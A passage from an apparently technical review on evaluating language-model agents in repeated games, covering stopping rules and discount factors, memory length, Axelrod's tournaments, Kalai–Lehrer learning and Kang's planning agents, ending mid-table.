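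The way the matches ended makes the comparison even harder. The prompt stated δ, but every match ran for 15 rounds, and the software weighted each round's score by the chance of reaching it. This removes the luck of drawing long or short matches, which is an advantage with only three repetitions. However, at δ = 0.7, fewer than one in a hundred matches that ended at random would reach round 15, so a model that reads that it has already played 14 rounds has some reason to doubt the stated δ.

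The weights also change with δ. Round 1 counts for about 30 percent of the score when δ is 0.7 but 13 percent when it is 0.9, so identical moves can produce different scores. This may explain part of the odd result under reputation, where payoffs fell as the future became more important. The models were more cooperative towards partners without a record, and nobody has a record in round 1, which counts more when δ is low. Comparing first-round choices directly would avoid both problems.

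### A peak at an intermediate length

In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried six values of δ from 0.70 to 0.95, giving expected lengths of 3.3 to 20 rounds. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, played one another in a prisoner's dilemma (called a "trust game" in the benchmark) with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1.

For most models, the average payoff per round peaked at about δ = 0.925, or 13 expected rounds, where cooperation was also near its highest. At higher δ, some models did better and others worse. Yue and colleagues suggest that reciprocity has too little time to settle in short matches and that long matches bring instability. Theory does not explain a decline, because a higher δ never weakens the incentive to cooperate with a grim-trigger partner.

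The peak suggests that the models play differently depending on the length of the match, but chance may have contributed. Yue and colleagues print the moves from ten matches between Gemini and DeepSeek at δ = 0.8. Gemini opened with cooperation in all ten and DeepSeek in five. Both cooperated to the end in those five matches, and in the other five they never cooperated in the same round. When a single opening move decides a whole match, the average at each δ depends on far fewer independent choices than there are rounds.

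Like *CoopEval*, this sweep can't show whether the models would stop cooperating when cooperation is no longer to their advantage. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium from δ = 1/3 and is risk dominant from 0.5, but the lowest value tested was 0.70.

### Known ends and missing ones

A known end gives a sharper test, because defecting in the last round earns more whatever the partner does. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers and gave them games with a stated length of ten rounds. Three patterns stood out:

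- Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in round 1 and still did so 57 percent of the time in round 10.
- Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in round 1 and more than 54 percent through round 9, then never in round 10.
- GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 percent of the time in every round.

Gemini 3 Pro clearly used the information about the ending. Full backward induction would have required it to defect from the start, but cooperating until the last round can be sensible for a player who isn't sure what the partner will do. GPT-5 Nano's play fits a habit of defecting, but backward induction predicts the same play, so a test with a known end can't by itself distinguish the two. Claude's cooperation in the last round is harder to interpret. Its written reasons mentioned fairness and mutual benefit, which suggests that it valued cooperation for its own sake. Affonso notes that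 the model may instead have failed to apply backward induction, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

A model's behaviour in one study may not carry over to another. GPT-4o mini cooperated about 50 percent of the time in Affonso's games and 87 percent or more in the tournaments that Payne and Alloui-Cros ran. The opponents, prompts and endings all differed, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them mattered, but it is evidence against assuming that GPT-4o mini cooperates at a fixed rate. Cooperation can also change greatly between model versions. Affonso found that it rose from 8 percent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent in Gemini 3 Flash, while among OpenAI's small models it fell from 50 percent in GPT-4o mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano. These results date from April 2026, so an evaluator using a later model should test it again.

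Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, looked at what happens when the prompt leaves out the length of the game. One of their games was a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Most of the agents ran on Gemini Pro. When the prompt told them to maximise profit in the current round only, they settled on the equilibrium of the stage game. When it gave a number of rounds and asked for the highest total profit, they recognised that the game was repeated but changed their output slowly. When it gave no length, they behaved as if switching at random between short-term and long-term play, which made the outcome unstable.

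Yao and colleagues give no figures for this instability and say it depends heavily on the model, so their observation is more a warning than a measurement. It still illustrates why results under a hidden end are hard to interpret.

The same agents changed their behavior when they knew when the game would end. In one game between two firms, the equilibrium output was 5 each, but both would earn more if each produced 3.75. They started at 5 and reached 3.75 by round 5. In a test of the endgame, one firm raised its output to 4.5 in round 9, and in the last round an agent chose the output that was best for itself. Instructions in the prompt may partly explain the earlier cooperation. For a related bidding game, Yao and colleagues print a prompt that advises agents to signal cooperation, match it and punish exploitation.

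### A check to run before the main experiment

The most useful evidence of whether a model responds to the ending is its opening move, which can't depend on what the partner has done. An evaluator can collect each observation by giving the model the instructions and asking for one move, so the test is fairly easy to run.

#### Values of δ on both sides of the threshold

The table lists a few conditions for a game with T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. The reward R is 3 in all but one row.

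| Condition | Best opening for a player who cares only about points |
|---|---|
| Single play | Defect |
| δ = 0.25 | Defect |
| δ = 0.45 | Defect |
| δ = 0.45, with R raised to 4 | Cooperate if the partner is at least 41% likely to use grim trigger |
| δ = 0.75 | Cooperate if the partner is at least 20% likely to use grim trigger |
| δ = 0.9 | Cooperate if the partner is at least 6% likely to use grim trigger |

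Raising R from 3 to 4 lowers the equilibrium threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 and the risk-dominance threshold from 0.6 to 0.4. A model that reacts only to the stated chance of continuing will treat the two rows at 0.45 alike, but one that weighs that chance against the payoffs may cooperate more in the row with R = 4. The evaluator should also run a single play with R = 4 to check whether the larger reward increases cooperation even without repetition.

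These predictions still depend on what the model expects its partner to do. Telling the model that its partner is a program using grim trigger, as Duffy and colleagues told their subjects, removes this uncertainty.

With 100 opening moves in each condition, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance. With 400, that threshold falls to about 7 points.

#### A known end of the same expected length

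As in Dal Bó's experiment, the evaluator can compare matches at δ = 0.75 with matches that the model is told will last four rounds. The comparison requires full matches, not just opening moves. A model that uses the information will defect more often in round 4 of the known-end match than in round 4 of the random-end matches that reach it. If the rates are the same, the model may have overlooked the stated ending, or it may value cooperation enough to forgo the gain from defecting in the last round. Asking the model how long the match lasts can help distinguish these explanations.

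#### A question about expected length

The evaluator should give the same instructions to a copy of the model that isn't playing and ask how many rounds it expects. The evaluator can also ask how many more rounds it would expect after five have been played. At δ = 0.75, the correct answer to the first question is four. The correct answer to the second is three if the model doesn't yet know whether the match will continue, and it would be the same after any other round. A model that expects fewer further rounds as the match goes on may start to defect around the average length, as some people do.

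The answers affect how to interpret the moves. Gemini's cooperation at a 75 percent chance of stopping looked like a failure to respond to incentives, but it would have been reasonable in a match expected to last four rounds. If a model gives the right length and still cooperates at δ = 0.25, habit or concern for the partner becomes a better explanation.

#### Reworded instructions

A model may react to a phrase instead of to the rule behind it. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, checked for this with GPT-4, an older model. In ten-round games, GPT-4 did not cooperate again with a partner that had defected once and then always cooperated. This did not change when they renamed or reordered the options, used points, dollars or coins, added cover stories, or lengthened the game. GPT-4 did cooperate again when the prompt added that the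 other player sometimes makes mistakes, but that sentence gives the model new information about its partner, so it changes the game as well as the wording.

The most important way to vary the description of the ending is to switch between "a 75 percent chance of another round" and "a 25 percent chance that the match ends". The two mean the same thing, so a model that confuses the chance of continuing with the chance of ending will play differently under the two wordings. The evaluator can also state the probability as a fraction or describe a die roll.

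The stated goal can also be ambiguous. In *Interactive Benchmarks*, the prompt gives the probability that the game ends as 1−δ, but it also sets the goal as the highest "expected discounted cumulative payoff under δ". A model could therefore discount payoffs on top of the risk of stopping. At δ = 0.70, the next round would then count for only 0.49 (0.70 × 0.70) as much as the current one, just below the game's risk-dominance threshold. Asking for the highest total number of points avoids this ambiguity.

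#### Reading the results

| Pattern across the conditions | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Cooperates everywhere, including in single plays, and gives the right length | A habit of cooperating, or concern for the partner |
| Defects everywhere, even at δ = 0.9 against a known grim-trigger partner | A habit of defecting |
| Defects in single plays and cooperates at every δ | Recognises a repeated game but ignores the chance of another round |
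| Cooperates only at high δ, and the change comes at a lower δ when R rises | Weighs the future against the payoffs |
| Changes its moves in line with a wrong estimate of the length | Responds to the ending but has misunderstood the rule |
| Changes more with the wording than with δ | No reliable response to the ending |

A model that ignores δ can still take part in an evaluation, but its cooperation is weak evidence of whether the prospect of future rounds sustains a norm. The evaluator should then not attribute the result to the stopping rule, and can choose match length mainly by how many rounds they want to observe. If a group mixes such a model with others that do respond to δ, the evaluator should report each model's results separately, because an average could show a moderate response to the ending that none of the models has.

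## Leaving room for more complex strategies

An agent may use a simple strategy only because the match is too short for a more complex one. In a ten-round match, an agent that plans to trust its partner for twelve rounds and then test them looks the same as one that cooperates unconditionally. To see more complex strategies, an evaluator has to give the agents enough rounds, history and room to reason.

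A strategy can become more complex, or deepen, in several ways:

- It can use more history, for example by counting the partner's defections over 20 rounds instead of responding only to the last one.
- It can model the partner, for example by using that count to judge whether the partner retaliates or moves at random.
- It can plan further ahead, as people do when they learn over many matches to defect earlier before a known end.
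- It can test the relationship with a defection, or repair it by cooperating after a quarrel.

### Counting the possible strategies

A strategy's memory length is the number of past rounds it takes into account. Each round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so a strategy with memory length n can face 4ⁿ different histories. A deterministic strategy, which always makes the same move after the same history, must specify one response to each history.

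| Memory length | Responses to specify | Possible strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 4 | 16 |
| 2 rounds | 16 | 65,536 |
| 3 rounds | 64 | About 18 billion billion |

These counts leave out the opening moves, when a strategy has less history to use. A strategy with a memory of three rounds can first use all of it in round 4, which only 51 percent of matches reach at δ = 0.8. Most possible strategies are useless, so the counts don't show how much of the strategy space good players need.

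### Axelrod's two tournaments

Around 1980, Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. The first tournament had 14 entries, and entrants knew that every match would last 200 rounds. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, won. Because entrants knew when each match would end, Axelrod still counted an entry as "nice" if it defected first only in the last couple of rounds. The eight nice entries took the top eight places.

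For the second tournament, Axelrod announced that matches would end at random, with a 0.00346 chance of stopping after each move. That gives a median length of 200 rounds and a mean of 289. He drew five lengths in advance and used them for every pair of programs. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) infer from Axelrod's reported average that the lengths were 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308. These average 151, about half the expected length, but even the shortest match left time for elaborate strategies.

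The 62 entrants knew the results of the first tournament and could design their programs accordingly, as Axelrod (1980), in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out. Many built programs that resembled tit-for-tat or cooperated well with it. Others looked for ways to exploit so much goodwill. Three entries show how much time such designs can need:

- **Danny Champion's program** cooperated for ten rounds and played tit-for-tat for the next fifteen. After that, it defected only in response to a defection, and only if the partner had cooperated less than 60 percent of the time. Even then it sometimes let the defection pass.
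- **Otto Borufsen's program** played much like tit-for-tat but tried to break out of runs of mutual or alternating defection. Every 25 rounds it checked whether the partner seemed random or hostile, and if so it switched to defection.
- **Craig Feathers's program**, Tranquilizer, usually cooperated for the first dozen or two rounds, then slipped in a defection. According to Axelrod's description, which Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.axelrod_second* reproduces, it defected more often if the partner kept cooperating, but never more than a quarter of the time while its average stayed at 2.25 points or above.

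In a ten-round match, Champion's program would look like one that always cooperates. At δ = 0.9, only 28 percent of matches reach round 13, when Tranquilizer might first defect, and 7 percent reach round 26, when Champion's program enters its last phase.

Tit-for-tat won again, helped by luck and by the many opponents designed with it in mind. When Knight and colleagues reran the tournament 25,000 times from the surviving code, tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the reruns and Borufsen's program won 31 percent. When they added more than 200 later strategies, tit-for-tat dropped out of the top 16, and the winner was a lookup table of 64 responses set by an evolutionary algorithm. But a trained strategy that remembered only one round came eleventh, ahead of Borufsen's program, which placed highest among the original entries. Much of the winners' advantage therefore probably came from training rather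 than longer memory.

Complexity also helped when moves could go wrong. With a 1 percent chance that a move would be flipped, Borufsen's program finished tenth among the original entries, ahead of tit-for-tat.

Comparing the two tournaments doesn't isolate the effect of the random end, because the number of entrants and what they knew about their rivals also changed.

### Letting memory grow by mutation

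In 1991, the physicist Kristian Lindgren published simulations in which strategies could evolve longer memories. A population of 1,000 players began with the four simplest strategies, which responded only to the partner's last move. Everyone played everyone else in an endless prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs and a 1 percent chance of error on each move. Strategies that scored above average became more common.

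One kind of mutation changed a single response. Another copied a strategy's whole list of responses, which lengthened its memory by one move without changing its behaviour. Later mutations could make the two copies differ, so a strategy could become more complex in small steps.

The mix of strategies in the population often stayed stable for a long time, then changed quickly when a new strategy disrupted it. The most durable strategies had a memory of four moves, or two full rounds. After a mistaken defection, two such players both defected for two rounds and then went back to cooperating. Two tit-for-tat players would have taken turns retaliating until another mistake interrupted them, and two grim-trigger players would have stopped cooperating for good.

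The payoffs explain why a memory of two rounds is useful here. Suppose that after one player defects, both defect for k rounds and then cooperate again. A player who defects on purpose gains 2 points at once and loses 2 points in each of the k rounds that follow. The threat deters defection if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

δ + δ² + … + δᵏ ≥ 1.

| Rounds of punishment (k) | Lowest δ that deters defection |
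|---|---|
| 1 | Only in an endless game, where δ = 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.54 |
| Permanent, as in grim trigger | 0.50 |

One round of punishment is never quite enough to deter defection if the match might end before the punishment comes. To punish for two rounds and then stop, players must remember two rounds so that they can tell the first round of mutual defection from the second.

Language models can have the same problem. Pal and colleagues found that, with one round of memory, the strategies of all five models they tested were equilibria in an endless game. When the game had a 1 percent chance of stopping after each round, only the strategies of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were still equilibria. Claude Sonnet 4's strategy always returned to cooperation after one round of mutual defection, so a partner could profit slightly by defecting in every round.

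### The case for simple strategies

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that in an endless game, a longer memory gives no advantage against a fixed opponent with a short memory. Suppose Ben responds only to the previous round, while Ann uses a long record of play. Over the whole match, Ann might cooperate 80 percent of the time after mutual cooperation, and at some other rate after each of the other three outcomes. A player who remembers only one round could replace Ann and cooperate at random with those same probabilities. Ben would respond as before, because he sees only the last round. Each outcome would occur just as often in the long run, so both average payoffs would stay the same.

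Strategies with short memories can also do well in tournaments. When Knight and colleagues added the entries from a later tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin to Axelrod's field, a generous strategy with a memory of one round won, and Borufsen's program came second.

Like Neyman, Dilip Abreu and Ariel Rubinstein treated strategies as machines, but their players prefer the one with fewer states when two machines earn the same payoff. Two grim-trigger machines are then no longer in equilibrium. They never use their punishment state against each other, so either player could switch to a smaller machine that always cooperates without losing any payoff. But once one player does this, the other can gain by defecting.

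In this model, players keep a threat only if they use it. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ of at least 0.62, both players could use a three-state machine that defects in the first two rounds, cooperates until either player defects, and then starts again. Both machines pass through their punishment states at the start of every match, so neither player can remove those states without losing points.

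Something similar could happen when developers train agents to use fewer tokens. If partners never defect during training, the agents may lose the reasoning that would make them respond to a defection. They would cooperate just as before, so the loss wouldn't show until someone tested how they respond to one.

#### Why short memory may not be enough in a changing population

Press and Dyson's proof finds a short-memory replacement for Ann's strategy against one opponent at a time. Ann may cooperate 80 percent of the time after mutual cooperation with Ben but only 30 percent with Carla, so a short-memory player would need a different strategy for each. A player that doesn't know who its partner is needs some history to find out. Borufsen's program used its 25-round checks for this. The proof also concerns long-run averages, so it doesn't account for payoffs lost while learning about a partner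 in a match that may soon stop.

In a population, the opponents also change, so a strategy has to do well against the current players and then resist newcomers, who may have longer memories. In 2017, Christian Hilbe and colleagues analysed strategies that cooperate only if both players made the same choice in each of the last k rounds. A single defection then leads to k rounds of punishment, as in the calculation above. These strategies evolved readily in their simulations. In 2024, Nikoleta Glynatsi and colleagues simulated players who respond to their partner's last one, two or three moves, and found that longer memory tended to increase cooperation. The benefit was largest when players used the exact order of the moves and not just the number of defections.

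These results are consistent with Press and Dyson. A short-memory strategy can score as well as a long-memory one against a given short-memory opponent, but a population whose members remember more can be better at keeping cooperation going. The simulations also select for strategies that use their memory well. Nobody has selected language models this way, so showing them more history could have a different effect.

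### Showing language models more history

Pal and colleagues also asked their five models for a move after each possible outcome of the last two rounds. When the last round had been mutual cooperation, four of the models cooperated whatever had happened before it. The fifth, Claude Sonnet 4, defected if its partner had exploited it in the earlier round. The extra round did not improve the models' strategies overall, because those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 were no longer equilibria.

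Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested much longer histories. Seven open-weight models each played copies of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a traveler's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. The models saw the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The prompt included the round number, a 99 percent chance of another round, and an instruction to seek the highest long-run total. Liu and colleagues ran each combination three times.

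The incentive to cooperate was very strong. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0 and δ = 0.99, cooperating is worthwhile if there is even a 1 percent chance that the partner is using grim trigger. The table shows how often some models cooperated, in percent.

| Model and game | No history | 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47 | 99 | 92 | 23 | 21 |
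| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods game | 0 | 73 | 75 | 23 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods game | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trust game | 0 | 100 | 51 | 33 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 12B, trust game | 1 | 0 | 51 | 32 | 10 |

A little history usually helped a great deal, since an agent without history cannot reward or punish. Beyond two rounds or so, more history often hurt. Liu and colleagues count a decline in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, although some declines were small. Mistral 7B, for example, fell from 38 to 35 percent in the trust game as its history grew from 2 to 80 rounds. A model could be steady in one game and collapse in another, so an evaluator can't choose a safe history length by testing a single game.

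It is unclear how these matches ended. Liu and colleagues write both that each match continued after each round with probability 0.99, up to a maximum of 500 rounds, and that each interaction lasted 500 rounds. With random stopping, matches would average about 100 rounds, and only about one in 150 would reach round 500. If every match did run to 500, the agents had growing reason to doubt the stated probability, as in *CoopEval*. How the matches ended affects the overall level of cooperation more than the comparison between history lengths, if they ended the same way at every length.

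#### What the agents remember

A longer history lengthens the prompt and keeps old defections in it. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the trust-game prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, though it recovered less when they left in more real rounds. Prompt length was therefore not the main problem. However, the invented record also gave each agent good evidence that its partner was trustworthy, so a careful player would also have cooperated more.

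In another test, agents that saw 2 rounds of history played agents that saw 80. The agents with the longer history cooperated less. For Llama 4 Scout in the trust game, the gap was 28 percentage points. In the public goods game, a single GPT-OSS-20B agent with a short history cooperated 33 percentage points more than the two long-history agents in its group. Both kinds of agent played in the same matches, so the difference comes from how they used the history.

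#### Reasoning about the record

The agents in these tests wrote out their reasoning before they moved. When Liu and colleagues asked only for the move, Llama 3.3's cooperation in the trust game with 80 rounds of history rose from 7 to 100 percent. Reasoning seems to have led the model to focus on past defections.

But leaving out the reasoning did not help every model. With 80 rounds of history, Gemma 3 cooperated 53 percent of the time in the public goods game when it reasoned and never when it didn't. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated less than 10 percent of the time in the trust game whether or not it reasoned.

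The content of the reasoning may matter more than the amount. In the combinations where cooperation held up, the models wrote more about long-term benefits. Liu and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B on examples of such reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose from 50 to 99.9 percent in that game and from 35 to 100 percent in the trust game, which was not in the training data. They chose the examples for their reasoning rather than the move, but 98 percent ended in cooperation. The model may have learned mainly to cooperate, and a model that always cooperates may be easy to exploit.

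### Longer episodes when helping is free

A longer match can also change results when no agent has anything to gain by defecting. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents lost nothing by sharing, and their prompts included an instruction to maximise the group's revenue. The prompts also showed the current round and the total number of rounds, so the agents knew when the match would end.

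Most runs lasted 20 rounds, and Yadav and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10 and 30. The table compares the number of completed tasks with the number completed by a simple program that always asked, shared and submitted at once. Two models have a range at 20 rounds because the paper gives two different totals.

| Model | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 79% | 83% |
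| DeepSeek-R1 | 76% | 41–46% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66% | 37–39% | 39% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% | 30% | 25% |
| o3 | 15% | 17% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10% | 6% | 4% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that longer episodes mostly preserve the order of the models. This holds at the top and bottom of the ranking, but a ten-round test would not have shown a large difference in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 mini each completed about 66 tasks in ten rounds, but in 30 rounds Claude completed 190 and GPT-5 mini completed 123. o3's score improved with more rounds, though it varied a lot between runs.

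Backward induction can't explain these differences, because withholding information earns nothing in any round. The longer episodes also gave the agents more to read, since the prompt included earlier messages, actions and private thoughts. GPT-5 mini may have done worse because of the extra rounds or the extra history, and this experiment can't separate the two.

A further test suggests that history might matter. Yadav and colleagues hid the other agents' revenues, the public system messages and each agent's own earlier thoughts. GPT-5 mini then completed 49 percent more tasks in 20 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15 percent fewer. The test hid all three at once, so it doesn't show which change helped or hurt.

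### What an evaluator should vary

Match length, visible history and reasoning budget can each change the result, and they often change together in ordinary experiments. A longer match puts more history in the prompt, which gives the model more to reason about. It is best to start from one standard setting and vary one factor at a time.

| What to vary | Example values | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
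| Match length | 10, 30 and 100 rounds | δ, the number of past rounds shown, the reasoning limit |
| Visible history | 1, 2, 5, 20 and 80 rounds | The match lengths, δ, the reasoning limit |
| Reasoning budget | None, short and long | The match lengths, δ, the number of past rounds shown |

**Match length** can change without changing δ if the evaluator uses guaranteed discounted rounds. With standard random stopping, the evaluator doesn't need separate short matches. The agents don't know how long a match will be, so the first ten rounds of a long match can serve as a ten-round test.

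**Visible history** should include at least one very short setting, because the largest changes in Liu and colleagues' study often came within the first ten rounds of history. To find out whether an agent uses older rounds, the evaluator can show it two histories with the same last round, only one of which includes an earlier defection, say ten rounds back. A few well-chosen pairs are usually enough, and testing every history soon requires too many answers. At 50 answers per history, as in Pal and colleagues' experiments, a memory of two rounds requires 800 answers and a memory of three requires 3,200.

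For the **reasoning budget**, the evaluator should check for answers that the software cut off, since these can look like defections. The evaluator should also repeat the comparison of history lengths with and without reasoning, because Llama 3.3 cooperated much less in the trust game with 80 rounds of history than with 2, but only when it reasoned first.

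## How learning agents settle on one convention

A long repeated game has many equilibria, and the folk theorem doesn't predict which one the players will reach. Calculating it in advance looks unpromising because, according to *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), finding even one equilibrium is intractable in general, and there seems to be no principled, computable way to choose among many. Real players rarely solve for an equilibrium. They respond to what they have seen, so the pattern they reach depends on how they learn and where they start.

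Learning agents may be unable to reach some equilibria. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) describes a 2003 proof by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that no stable learning process can converge to all equilibria if it is uncoupled, meaning that players adapt without using one another's payoffs.

### Learning to predict the other player

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who begin with beliefs about their partners' strategies, update those beliefs by Bayes' rule after each round, and always follow the plan with the highest expected payoff. Kalai and Lehrer proved that such players learn to predict how the match will continue, and that their play becomes almost the same as in some equilibrium of the repeated game.

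The key assumption is that each player's initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth". They can be badly wrong about what is likely, but they must not rule out anything that can happen. For example, a player who is certain that the partner either always cooperates or always defects cannot explain a partner who cooperates and later retaliates.

Suppose Ann and Ben play at δ = 0.9, and each thinks the other uses either grim trigger or always defect. Cooperating is then worthwhile for each player who thinks the other has at least about a 6 percent chance of using grim trigger.

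- If both put that chance at 10 percent, both cooperate in round 1. Each now knows that the other is not a constant defector, and they cooperate from then on.
- If both put it at 5 percent, both defect in round 1. Each becomes certain that the other always defects, and neither ever cooperates.

Both pairs learn in the same way and reach an equilibrium, but the cooperating pair earns three times as much per round as the defecting pair. The defecting players' predictions also come true, so nothing they see gives them a reason to try cooperating.

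What the players converge to also depends on their patience. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) points out that if Kalai and Lehrer's players care almost entirely about the current round, they converge to an equilibrium of the stage game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. In some other games, very patient players cannot settle into repeating a stage-game equilibrium.

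#### Nachbar's objection

In papers from 1997 and 2005, John Nachbar argued that players may be unable to have a grain of truth and respond optimally at the same time. The difficulty is easiest to see in matching pennies, where Ann and Ben each show heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ.

Suppose neither player randomises and each can predict the other. Ann plans to match the move she expects from Ben. Ben predicts her move and shows the opposite side, so Ann's prediction is wrong. If Ann adds Ben's actual strategy to the ones she considers, her best reply changes to one that Ben may not have considered.

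*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) presents the objection as a list of conditions that no set of strategies can meet together. For example, players must learn to predict each other, and each must have a nearly optimal reply within the set. The paper avoids the contradiction by dropping another condition, purity, which concerns strategies that don't randomise.

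A rational player randomises only between equally good actions. In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that small random changes to the payoffs can therefore prevent players from learning to predict each other or reaching an equilibrium.

Nachbar's result assumes that no player has an action that is always at least as good as the others. Defecting is such an action in a single prisoner's dilemma, so the result in this form doesn't cover that game. Thomas Norman narrowed the problem further in 2022 by showing that players need to predict and respond well only along the path that play takes, though games like matching pennies are still a problem.

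### Agents that sample from their beliefs

Kalai and Lehrer's players always choose the best plan given their beliefs, but language models don't reliably do this. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) treats language models as agents that draw one guess about the partner's strategy from their beliefs and choose the best plan against that guess. An agent that is 90 percent sure its partner uses tit-for-tat will plan for tit-for-tat nine times in ten and for another strategy otherwise.

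Kang proves a limit on how much an agent can lose by doing this. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the expected loss is no more than the chance that two independent draws from the agent's beliefs differ. For an agent that is 90 percent sure of one strategy and gives another 10 percent, the limit is

1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18.

At 99 percent and 1 percent, it falls to about 0.02. Confusing two strategies also doesn't lower the agent's payoffs if both strategies would give it the same payoffs whatever it did from then on. The agent therefore responds almost optimally once experience has ruled out the wrong guesses that would lower its payoffs.

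Kang's theorem states that if every player learns in this way, then with probability 1 play eventually stays close to an equilibrium of the remaining game. The theorem requires that each agent consider a finite list of strategies that includes the partner's true strategy, and that play eventually expose the wrong ones. Agents must also carry out the plans they select, and the theorem excludes games like matching pennies.

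The theorem doesn't establish how many rounds this takes or which equilibrium the players reach. The condition on the list is also hard to meet when both players learn. Kang checks it for lists of eight simple strategies, assuming the partner follows one of them. A partner that keeps drawing new guesses and replanning follows a more complicated rule, which may not be on the list.

Kang proves a weaker result for agents that predict only the next move and choose the best reply to it, namely that they converge to an equilibrium of the stage game. These agents have no reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

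### One-step and planning agents in five games

Kang tested both kinds of agent using Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model. Two copies of the model played each other in five games:

- In a coordination game called battle of the sexes, both players want to match but prefer different outcomes.
- The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 5, 3, 0 and −5.
- In a promotion game, two brands choose between a regular price, a promotion and a price war.
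- In the Samaritan game, one player decides whether to help, and the other decides whether to work.
- In the lemons game, a seller chooses the quality of a product, and a buyer decides whether to buy it.

The copies chose their moves in one of three ways. In the direct version, the model named a move with its reasoning switched off. In the one-step version, it predicted the other player's next move and then chose its own. In the planning version, the model named the other player's strategy from a list, and ordinary code simulated the possible replies and played the best one.

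Kang ran 20 matches for each game and method. The table shows how often play fitted the stated pattern in rounds 190 to 200.

| Method | Any equilibrium move | A specified cooperative pattern | The same pattern, with unknown payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 100% in four games, 0% in the lemons game | 0% | 0–10% |
| One-step | 100% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Planning | 100% | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

The "any equilibrium move" column counts both mutual defection and mutual cooperation as successes, so its scores are weak evidence of whether agents can sustain cooperation. The methods differ much more clearly in the other columns. In the prisoner's dilemma with known payoffs, the planning agents followed the cooperative pattern in all but one of the 220 scored rounds, and the one-step agents never did. When agents had to learn the payoffs from noisy private observations, the planning agents still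 did best but became less reliable.

In the tests of a specified pattern, however, the prompts told all agents to strongly expect the other player to use the cooperative strategy. This largely settled the choice of equilibrium for them. The planning agents showed that they could carry out a cooperative pattern, but not that they would have found it without help.

The scores are also a more limited measure of Qwen's own abilities than they appear. In the one-step version, Qwen had to say which option was best for it "in this round", which directed its attention away from later rounds. In the planning version, code chose the moves. Qwen couldn't reason freely about the whole match in any version, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have cooperated if it could.

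#### What the experiment says about endings

Each match had 200 guaranteed rounds, followed by random stopping with δ = 0.75, for an average of 203 rounds. Only guaranteed rounds were scored. A player in round 190 knew at least ten more rounds would follow, so the results don't show how the agents behave when any round could be the last.

Kang also describes control games with a fixed length and argues that a difference in results between the two endings would show that future payoffs matter. But Kang reports no results from these controls, and the lengths suggested in an appendix are only one or two rounds. They are based on the lowest δ at which cooperation can last, not on the actual length of the matches. A known end at round 203 would be a much closer comparison.

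### Conventions in a population that makes mistakes

Kalai and Lehrer's players learn about one partner over a long match. In a large population, an agent may meet each partner only once, so it has to rely on what others have done. Peyton Young modelled this situation in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993). Whenever two agents meet, each chooses the best reply to a random sample of recent play, but occasionally chooses something else by mistake.

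Suppose the agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, and each agent either uses grim trigger or always defects. An agent's opening move shows which strategy it is using. A public record lists the opening moves from the last 30 matches, and each agent looks at ten of these moves before choosing its strategy.

If everyone has been defecting, an agent that samples ten past moves sees ten defections and defects too. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worthwhile if at least one in seven partners uses grim trigger, so two mistaken cooperations in the sample are enough to make an agent cooperate. If several later agents happen to sample the same two moves, cooperation can spread without any further mistakes. An agent would abandon cooperation only if it saw at least nine defections in its sample.

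| δ | Mistakes needed to leave defection | Mistakes needed to leave cooperation | Convention favoured in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
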